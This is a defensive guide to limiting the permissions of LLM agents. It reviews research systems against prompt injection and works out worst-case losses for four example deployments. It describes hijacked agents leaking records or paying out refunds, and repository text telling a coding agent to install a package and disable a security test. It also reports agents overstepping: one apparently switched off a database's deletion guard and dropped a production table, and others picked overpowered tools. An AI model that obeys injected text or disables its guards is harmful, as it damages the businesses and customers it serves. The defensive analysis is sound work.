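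*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a system for controlling attacks that pass between agents. SEAgent labels each agent, tool and document store and tracks the information that flows between them. Its rules then block an action, allow it or require the user's decision. No attack succeeded in tests on two security benchmarks. The design assumes that the tools themselves are trustworthy, and it depends on someone choosing the right labels and rules.

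### Systems that narrow permissions during a task

Labels and ceilings still need someone to decide what each task requires. Several research systems try to automate that decision. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use a model to write the rules and ordinary code to enforce them:

1. A model reads the user's request and writes rules for the tools, such as "allow a Slack message only if the recipient is Alice".
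2. Before each tool call, the code compares the call with the rules. It refuses any call that no rule allows.
3. After the call, the model may propose new rules that take account of the result.
4. A solver, a program that settles questions of logic, checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones refused.
5. If not, the new rules take effect automatically. Otherwise, an approver has to accept them.

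New rules take effect automatically only if they allow no calls that the current rules block. An injected instruction might fool the model into proposing looser rules, but those rules can't take effect without approval. In tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks, only 6% of rule updates needed approval.

Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o for both the agent and the rules, and approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. The rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion. The researchers left out two attacks that trick the agent into booking a different hotel, because booking is a permitted action. Progent would not stop real attackers from using such tricks.

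The main tests used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and newer models are less vulnerable even without Progent. With Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that injected text may loosen Progent's rules during an update and that the system doesn't cover attacks on the agent's written answers. The solver addresses the first problem only if the approver refuses bad expansions. It doesn't address the second, so a hijacked support agent could still give an employee false information.

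Risk-aware gating hides dangerous tools until the task justifies them. Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, describe each tool by what it needs, what it produces, its risk and the authorization it requires. The software searches for the sequence of tools that reaches the goal with the lowest score:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

A low-risk tool has a risk value of 0, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. The default λ is 2, so one high-risk tool adds as much to the score as eight extra steps. The software then shows the model only the next tools in the sequence and hides any risky tool whose authorization is missing. For example, the email-sending tool stays hidden until a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. If no tool can supply the authorization, the software stops and calls for a person.

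Iyer and Suresh Babu tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-OSS 120B, on 80 simulated tasks with three injections each. Risk-aware gating never let the attacker's high-risk call through, while a similar system that ignored risk did so in 25% of trials. The rates were the same for every model because no model can call a tool that isn't available. The test therefore confirms that the gate works but provides little information about the models. The gate also depends on where the authorization comes from, and it fails if text in an email can mark the recipient as confirmed. It doesn't check what the agent sends once the sending tool is available, so the shop would still need limits on the values.

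*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's tools into five levels: reading, writing, running programs, using the network and destroying data. Each tool gets a token that expires and works a limited number of times. When a judging model confirms a suspected attack, the system restores the last saved state and removes the most dangerous level still available. Repeated attacks reduce the agent to read-only access.

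The table compares these systems. The baseline is an unprotected agent, except for risk-aware gating, where it is the similar system that ignores risk.

| System and test | Agent's model | Attack success, without and with | Task completion, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9%, 1.0% | Roughly unchanged |
| Progent, ASB (ten kinds of agent) | GPT-4o | 70.3%, 3.9% | Roughly unchanged |
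| Risk-aware gating, RiskGate | Seven models | 25%, 0% | 100%, 100% on tasks that need a risky tool |
| SafeHarness, 200 tasks, one agent | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.2%, 26.4% | 95.3%, 94.3% |
| SafeHarness, same tasks, agent and critic | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.4%, 20.2% | 86.5%, 77.9% |

The tests differ too much to rank the systems, but more than a quarter of the attacks on SafeHarness's single agent still succeeded. This is probably partly because SafeHarness relies in part on a model to recognise attacks, while Progent and risk-aware gating can block a call even if nothing has recognised the attack. A safety policy in the prompt alone reduced the single agent's attack success rate to 38.7%, almost half of the reduction SafeHarness achieved.

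MiniScope aims instead to request as few permissions from the user as possible. It groups tools by the scopes of services such as Gmail, and a solver finds the smallest set of permissions that covers the agent's plan. The user approves any new permissions, much as on a phone. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate was still 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user. Zhu and colleagues also used the solver to find six real connectors with more permissions than they needed. MiniScope doesn't restrict calls within an approved scope, so a scope that covers both editing and deleting allows both. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the smallest set is unique. If two sets are equally small, someone still has to choose which data to expose.

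*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) audits an agent's tools before deployment, then at run time gives the agent only the tools each step needs. The aim is to avoid permissions that are too broad, as well as ones so narrow that tasks fail. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, limits an agent's capabilities by its role and task, and also forbids certain combinations of them. In the shop, one such rule could prevent an agent from both reading customer records and emailing suppliers in the same task.

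Models still don't limit themselves reliably. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the eleven agents chose a more powerful one in over 30% of cases. For a few regular tasks, like the shop's, hand-written operations are simpler and easier to check than any of these systems. The research systems make more sense for general assistants, whose tasks nobody can list in advance.

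### When to widen or withdraw access

The Australian Signals Directorate advises widening access in phases but leaves the thresholds to each organisation. The shop could decide when to widen access based on the agent's error record, whether there is a tested way to undo mistakes, and any changes to the tools or model.

Propose-only access lets a business record an agent's errors at little risk. Suppose employees review 1,000 proposed refunds of $40 and reject 12. If the agent had paid them all itself, the shop would have lost $480 on those 12 but saved $1,000 in employees' time, assuming each review costs $1. That favours letting the agent pay small refunds itself. But if employees approve refunds without reading them, the record will understate the agent's errors, so a second person should check a random sample without seeing the first decision. The shop should also add some test emails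 containing injected instructions, because a trial without attacks gives little evidence of how the agent handles them.

The shop should widen access only for actions it has practised undoing. Staff can restore last night's backup to a separate database, check the records and time the work. If the restoration takes six hours, the shop has to be able to trade for six hours without those records. Payments and sent emails can't be undone this way, so the shop has to rely on caps and approval for them.

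An agent that gets a new tool, a changed tool description or a new model should return to propose-only access until it passes the tests again. This applies even when the change seems minor, such as a switch to a cheaper model. Anthropic's incident agent found a new route to the source code when only its model had changed.

A business should withdraw an agent's permissions more quickly than it expands them. The Australian Signals Directorate advises automatic restrictions when an agent behaves unexpectedly. Even a refused attempt to pay a stranger is reason enough. SafeHarness also restores access automatically, after as few as five safe actions. That seems too fast for a shop, because a hijacked agent could make five harmless lookups and then try again. An employee should find the cause before restoring any access.

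*CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each action correctly from making sure that permissions don't outlast their use. After withdrawing access, the shop should therefore try the agent's old credential directly against the payment service and confirm that the service rejects it.

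## Four configurations and their worst cases

A business can check a planned deployment by writing down its limits and calculating the harm they still allow. This works for an internal document assistant, an analyst's agent on a production database, a coding agent and a customer-service agent that issues refunds. Each example combines companies' published settings with invented ones, and the last column of its table shows which are which.

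### How to calculate the worst case

Many kinds of harm build up one record or one payment at a time. The worst case is then

W = min(R, r × t)

where R is everything the agent can reach, r is the fastest rate the limits allow, and t is the time until someone stops the agent. If an agent can reach 1,000 records and read 50 an hour, it exposes 300 in six hours. After 20 hours it has exposed all 1,000, and more time makes no difference.

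The formula is less useful for deletion, because one command can empty a table. At PocketOS, everything the token could delete was immediately at risk, so only a smaller R would have helped.

Noticing the problem doesn't end it. Existing tokens may still work, and OpenAI adds that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way, so staff also have to end the task. Clinton expected anything unusual from Anthropic's incident agent to show up within minutes, because the company's security monitoring received every action. Clinton also cites a 2026 Ponemon Institute report in which organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident. The examples here assume six hours, which a small company could manage by checking its alerts once per shift.

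A limit belongs in the calculation only if the agent can't change it. Altinity's *Is It Safe?* describes a coding agent that deleted a production table on 3 June from ClickHouse, an analytics database with a setting that blocks the deletion of large tables. The agent appears to have first switched this limit off by setting it to zero.

### An assistant for internal documents

Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026), in *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent*, describe an assistant that answers OpenAI employees' questions from Slack, Google Docs, Notion and the company's data warehouse. Employees can use it to query only the tables they already have permission to see, and a separate service checks access to documents. Clinton describes similar limits for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. A company could combine the two designs like this:

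| | Setting | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer employees' questions from contracts, policies and meeting notes | Xu and colleagues, simplified |
| Zone | A harness and a search server with no route to production systems | Clinton |
| Permitted destinations | The model provider only, through a proxy | Clinton for the proxy; the list is invented |
| Credential | The permissions of the employee who asks | Xu and colleagues |
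| Access mode | Read-only, with no tools for sending or deleting | Clinton |
| Decision points | An administrator enables each source, and each employee then connects their own account | Clinton |
| Worst case | An employee sees any document their own account can open, or acts on a false answer | Invented |
| Unprotected | Documents that someone has shared too widely; false text inside documents | Invented |

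Suppose the company has 50,000 documents, and a typical employee can open 2,000 of them. The table shows what happens without the employee's own permissions, the closed network, or both.

| Limits in force | Documents open to the employee | Documents an outsider could obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2,000 | None |
| Employee's permissions, but web access is on | 2,000 | Up to 2,000 |
| Closed network, but one shared account for everyone | 50,000 | None |
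| Neither | 50,000 | Up to 50,000 |

The employee's permissions protect colleagues from one another, and the closed network protects the company from outsiders. The zero for outsiders depends on showing the assistant's answers as plain text, which prevents leaks through images.

OpenAI's own assistant can search the web, so it belongs in the second row unless something else restricts its searches. Each search can send out only a small amount of data. If one query carries 100 characters, an assistant following an injected instruction would need 50 queries to send out a 5,000-character contract, but only one to send out a password.

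The figure of 2,000 documents applies to one employee. If an attacker gets a poisoned document into the shared files, it can affect everyone whose question leads the model to retrieve it, and the chief executive can probably open far more than 2,000 documents. With web access on, the attacker could collect documents from each of these employees in turn.

Shared memory can also get around the employee's permissions. OpenAI's assistant offers to save corrections, either for one person or for everyone. Saved corrections make its answers more accurate, but one saved for everyone could contain a figure from a restricted table. The company could keep memories personal by default and have someone review each one before sharing it.

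Detection requires some setup. Cowork can send a record of every tool call to a company's monitoring system, but Clinton wrote in July that Cowork activity did not yet appear in Anthropic's formal audit logs. A company that relies on those logs alone could take weeks to notice a problem. Once staff notice one, an administrator can disconnect every data source for all users with one switch, including in sessions already running.

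### An analyst's agent on a production database

Envoy, which makes software for office sign-in and security, lets engineers use an agent to investigate faults in live systems. Mun (2026) explains in *When writing the code is the easy part* that an engineer first requests access and a person approves it. The agent can then query read-only replicas for a short time through an internal tool server. The server replaces sensitive values with stand-ins before the model receives them, and the request fails if this replacement fails. The same person always gets the same stand-in, so the agent can connect two records without learning whose they are.

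*How we let Claude debug our production FMS in minutes*, by the logistics company Wove, describes a different design in which the agent sends structured requests instead of SQL, much as Evil Martians' Ocean does for restricted tables. The server returns at most 1,000 rows per query, logs every request and issues tokens that last 15 minutes. If something needs changing, the agent proposes new code or writes a script for a person to review.

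Both companies report saving a lot of time with read-only access alone. Mun says that checking whether a feature works now takes about ten seconds instead of half an hour, and Wove gives an example of work that took 90 seconds instead of two to three hours. These are the companies' own estimates, but they suggest that an investigating agent can be very useful without write access.

The configuration below is for a retailer with 200,000 customer records.

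| | Setting | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find out why orders fail and answer questions about sales | Adapted from Mun and Wove |
| Zone | An internal tool server in front of a read replica | Mun |
| Permitted destinations | The model provider only | Invented |
| Credential | Access for one working day after a person approves a request | Mun; the length is invented |
| Access mode | Read-only structured requests, 100 rows per call and 20 calls an hour | Wove; the numbers are invented |
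| Decision points | Approval at the start, but none for each query | Mun |
| Worst case | 12,000 customer records exposed in six hours | Calculated |
| Unprotected | Everything the agent reads enters the model provider's systems; an analyst can copy results elsewhere | Invented |

The calculation conservatively counts a record as exposed once the agent reads it, even though the closed network should stop most of these records from reaching an outsider. It also leaves out Envoy's stand-ins. Each row of the next table changes the limits.

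| Limits in force | Calculation | Records exposed |
|---|---|---|
| None | One query returns everything | 200,000 |
| 100 rows per call, 20 calls an hour, stopped after six hours | 100 × 20 × 6 | 12,000 |
| The same, but no row limit | The first call returns everything | 200,000 |
| The same, but no call limit | At one call per second, 2,000 calls take 33 minutes | 200,000 |
| The same, but nobody notices | 2,000 an hour for 100 hours | 200,000 |
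| The same, but access expires after one hour | 100 × 20 × 1 | 2,000 |
| One record per ticket, 20 tickets an hour, stopped after six hours | 1 × 20 × 6 | 120 |

A row limit or a call limit alone gives almost no protection against an agent reading the whole database, yet published descriptions often mention only one of them. Platonov and Turner describe a limit of 500 rows per query. At one query per second, an agent could read all 200,000 records in under seven minutes. With Wove's limit of 1,000 rows, it would take 200 seconds at the same rate, well within the life of a 15-minute token. Wove's post mentions no limit on calls. Altinity limits calls to 100 queries a minute, which stops an agent from flooding the database, but at 100 rows per query the agent could still read every record in 20 minutes.

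Some databases can enforce the rate directly. An example from ClickHouse limits a role to 10 result rows every 10 seconds, which would allow 21,600 rows in six hours. A quota of 2,000 rows an hour would match the retailer's limits. But if the counter resets on the hour, a six-hour attack can span seven counting periods and expose 14,000 records.

A row limit also depends on each row describing only one customer. An agent that writes its own SQL can join every email address into one piece of text, which the database returns as a single row. Wove's structured requests prevent this because they don't allow arbitrary functions. If an analyst's agent needs full SQL, the tool server should limit the size of each answer as well as the number of rows.

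Reducing R doesn't always reduce the worst case. Altinity shows how to restrict a role to orders from one region. If that region had a quarter of the retailer's customers, the agent could reach 50,000 records instead of 200,000, but it would still expose 12,000 in six hours. The restriction would reduce the exposure only if the attack lasted longer than 25 hours, so it is useful when detection is slow but is a poor substitute for a rate limit.

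Access that expires takes the least effort of the improvements in the table, because it ends the attack even if nobody has noticed it. It works only if a person has to approve the renewal, because the attack continues if the harness can renew a 15-minute token automatically.

One record per ticket is by far the strongest limit. Even if an attack went unnoticed for 67 days, with tickets arriving day and night, it would expose 32,160 records, about a sixth of the total. The limit suits a support agent, which helps one customer at a time, but not an analyst who needs thousands of orders at once to find out why sales fell in March. Envoy's stand-ins are a better choice for that work because they let the agent read many records without customers' names, though an unusual order on a known date may still identify the customer.

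### A coding agent in a private repository

In an example from OpenAI, a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a parser. The agent is allowed to read the code in a private repository, run approved tests and open a draft pull request, but not to merge the draft or put code into production.

| | Setting | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Fix one bug in a parser | OpenAI |
| Zone | A temporary virtual machine with no production keys | Clinton |
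| Permitted destinations | The model provider, the repository and the company's own store of approved software packages | OpenAI for limiting outbound traffic; the list is invented |
| Credential | A short-lived token for this repository | OpenAI, with details invented |
| Access mode | Propose-only | OpenAI |
| Decision points | A person reviews the draft and merges it | OpenAI and Clinton |
| Worst case | Wasted time and a harmful draft | OpenAI |
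| Unprotected | A flaw that the reviewer misses; source code sent to the model provider | Invented |

In OpenAI's example, the repository contains instructions for the agent to install an unapproved dependency (a software package the program needs) and disable a security test. OpenAI's solution is to block the unsafe changes with dependency and repository rules, whatever the agent attempts.

The two instructions need different defences. Installing a package can run its code immediately on the agent's machine, before there is a draft to review, so the ban on merging doesn't stop that code from running. In this configuration, the installation fails because the package isn't in the company's store and the machine can't reach any other source.

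Disabling a test is a change to the code, so it appears in the draft. A busy reviewer could miss it, especially if the remaining tests pass. The company should run its required tests from a copy that the agent can't edit. The security test then runs on the draft even if the agent has disabled it in its own branch.

Removing one limit at a time gives these results:

- **The agent may merge.** A harmful change can reach production in minutes if the company releases merged code automatically. The worst case grows from a bad draft to anything the program can do with its production access.
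- **The network is open.** The agent can upload the whole repository to a stranger, along with any keys in it. This needs no merge, and no reviewer would see it.
- **Any package is allowed.** A stranger's code can run on the temporary machine. The closed network still limits what it can send out, and the missing production keys limit what it can change.
- **The token covers every repository.** The agent can read all the company's code and open drafts in projects whose reviewers know nothing about the task.

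The ban on merging protects production, and the closed network protects the source code. The package rule matters less while both are in place, but it would be the main defence if the isolation software had a flaw.

Review is a weaker limit than the ban on merging because reviewers miss things. Suppose a reviewer overlooks a well-hidden flaw in 5% of harmful drafts. If a hijacked agent opens 20 such drafts and the reviewer judges each independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the repository accepts only three drafts from the agent before someone investigates, the chance falls to 14%. A reviewer who caught one harmful draft would probably grow suspicious of the rest, so the actual chances may be lower.

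An agent can open too many drafts even when no one is attacking it. LegalZoom's *Earning the Right to Act* describes an agent that investigates faults and can propose fixes. Each time it restarted, it had no record of its earlier work, so it posted conflicting explanations and duplicate pull requests for a single incident. LegalZoom made it search for existing pull requests before opening a new one and added a guard against simultaneous runs. A fixed limit on open drafts would have contained the problem even before anyone understood its cause.

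### A customer-service agent that issues refunds

Businesses can now buy ready-made refund agents. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reported on 1 December that AWS had added them to Amazon Connect Customer, its software for customer service departments.

AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* gives a small example of how to limit an agent. The agent's calls pass through a gateway, which runs outside the agent's code and checks each call against written rules. The only rule permits refunds below $1,000, and the gateway refuses everything else. In a test, it allows a $500 refund and refuses one of $2,000.

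The example is a good starting point, but a business shouldn't copy it unchanged. The rule has no lower limit, so a refund of minus $500 would pass, and the payment code behind the gateway would have to reject it. The tool's only input is an amount, so that code must also decide who gets the money. AWS turns off the gateway's login to keep the tutorial simple, and tells customers to turn it on for real use.

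For the online shop, the configuration could look like this:

| | Setting | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Refund lost parcels and draft a reply | Invented |
| Zone | Its own harness and tool servers, separate from other agents | Invented |
| Permitted destinations | The model provider, the courier, the payment company and the mail service | Invented |
| Credential | Access to the customer and order on the current ticket | Invented |
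| Access mode | One refund operation with a cap of $50 per refund and $500 a day | AWS for the cap per refund; the amounts are invented |
| Decision points | An employee approves larger refunds and sends each reply | Adapted from LegalZoom |
| Worst case | $500 in refunds and 120 customer records in six hours | Calculated |
| Unprotected | Wrong courier records; false statements in a reply that the employee approves | Invented |

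The 120 records are calculated the same way as for the database, using one record per ticket and 20 tickets an hour. The shop's refund code also pays only for parcels the courier lists as lost, only once per order, and only to the card used for that order.

For refunds, R is the total the agent could pay on all qualifying orders. Assume the courier lists 60 lost parcels that the shop has not yet refunded, each worth at least $50, and that the shop has 20,000 past orders of the same kind. A hijacked agent can pay one refund per second, and someone stops it after six hours.

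| Limits in force | Calculation | Most the agent can pay out |
|---|---|---|
| All | Daily cap | $500 |
| No cap per refund | Daily cap | $500 |
| No daily cap | 60 parcels × $50 | $3,000 |
| No courier check | Daily cap | $500 |
| No daily cap or courier check | 20,000 orders × $50, in about five and a half hours | $1,000,000 |
| Daily cap replaced by $500 per session, and no courier check | $500 × 120 tickets | $60,000 |

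The daily cap limits the total. If the six hours include midnight, the agent can use two days' caps and pay out $1,000. The cap per refund doesn't change the total as long as the daily cap works, but it spreads the money over at least ten orders, which would make it harder for a thief to collect.

The daily cap limits refunds to $500 with or without the courier check, but the check changes who gets the money. With the check on, most of it would go to customers whose parcels really were lost and who would have been owed refunds anyway. The loss would come mainly from customers who had already accepted a replacement. Without the check, an attacker could place several orders, receive them and get the money back.

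The last row of the table shows a realistic mistake. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* shows how to add up the amounts an agent has moved, and one of its examples limits the total over 24 hours. The gateway counts only within one session, so this limit is not a daily cap, though it looks like one. The caller also supplies the session identifier. If the shop's harness starts a new session for each ticket, the total resets to zero 120 times in six hours. AWS warns that its similar limit on the number of calls is not a security control against a determined caller. The shop should keep the daily total in its payment code, where every session adds to the same sum.

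The session rules are still useful for other checks. One allows a transfer only to an account returned by an earlier lookup in the same session, which would stop an agent from transferring to an invented account number. Another blocks transfers for three minutes after the gateway refuses a request.

Refunds above the cap need a person's approval. *What can agents actually do?* suggests requiring approval for refunds over $100, and also for any refund larger than 99% of those for orders of a similar size. The second rule would catch a $45 refund on an order where the shop normally gives back $5.

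LegalZoom uses a strict form of propose-only access for corrections to customers' records. The agent's proposal appears in a Slack thread, where only members of an authorised group can approve it. In the stricter version, people can't approve their own requests. After approval, the software checks that the record hasn't changed in the meantime. For the shop, that check would prevent refunding an order twice if a colleague had already refunded it while the request was waiting.

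A low daily cap also creates manual work. The shop issues 300 refunds a month averaging $40, or about $400 a day. The $500 cap leaves room for 12 refunds of that size. If refunds arrive independently at an average of ten a day, they will exceed the cap on about one day in five, and employees will have to issue the rest by hand. Refunds would exceed a $700 cap on only about five days a year, but the higher cap would add $200 to the worst case.

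Either cap would still allow a slow theft. An attacker who took $100 a day would bring the daily total to about $500. The shop also reaches that amount on ordinary busy days, so an alarm based on the daily total would rarely reveal the theft. Over 67 days the shop would lose $6,700. Comparing each week's refunds with the courier's list of lost parcels would expose the theft much sooner, as long as an employee gets the list directly from the courier and not from the agent.
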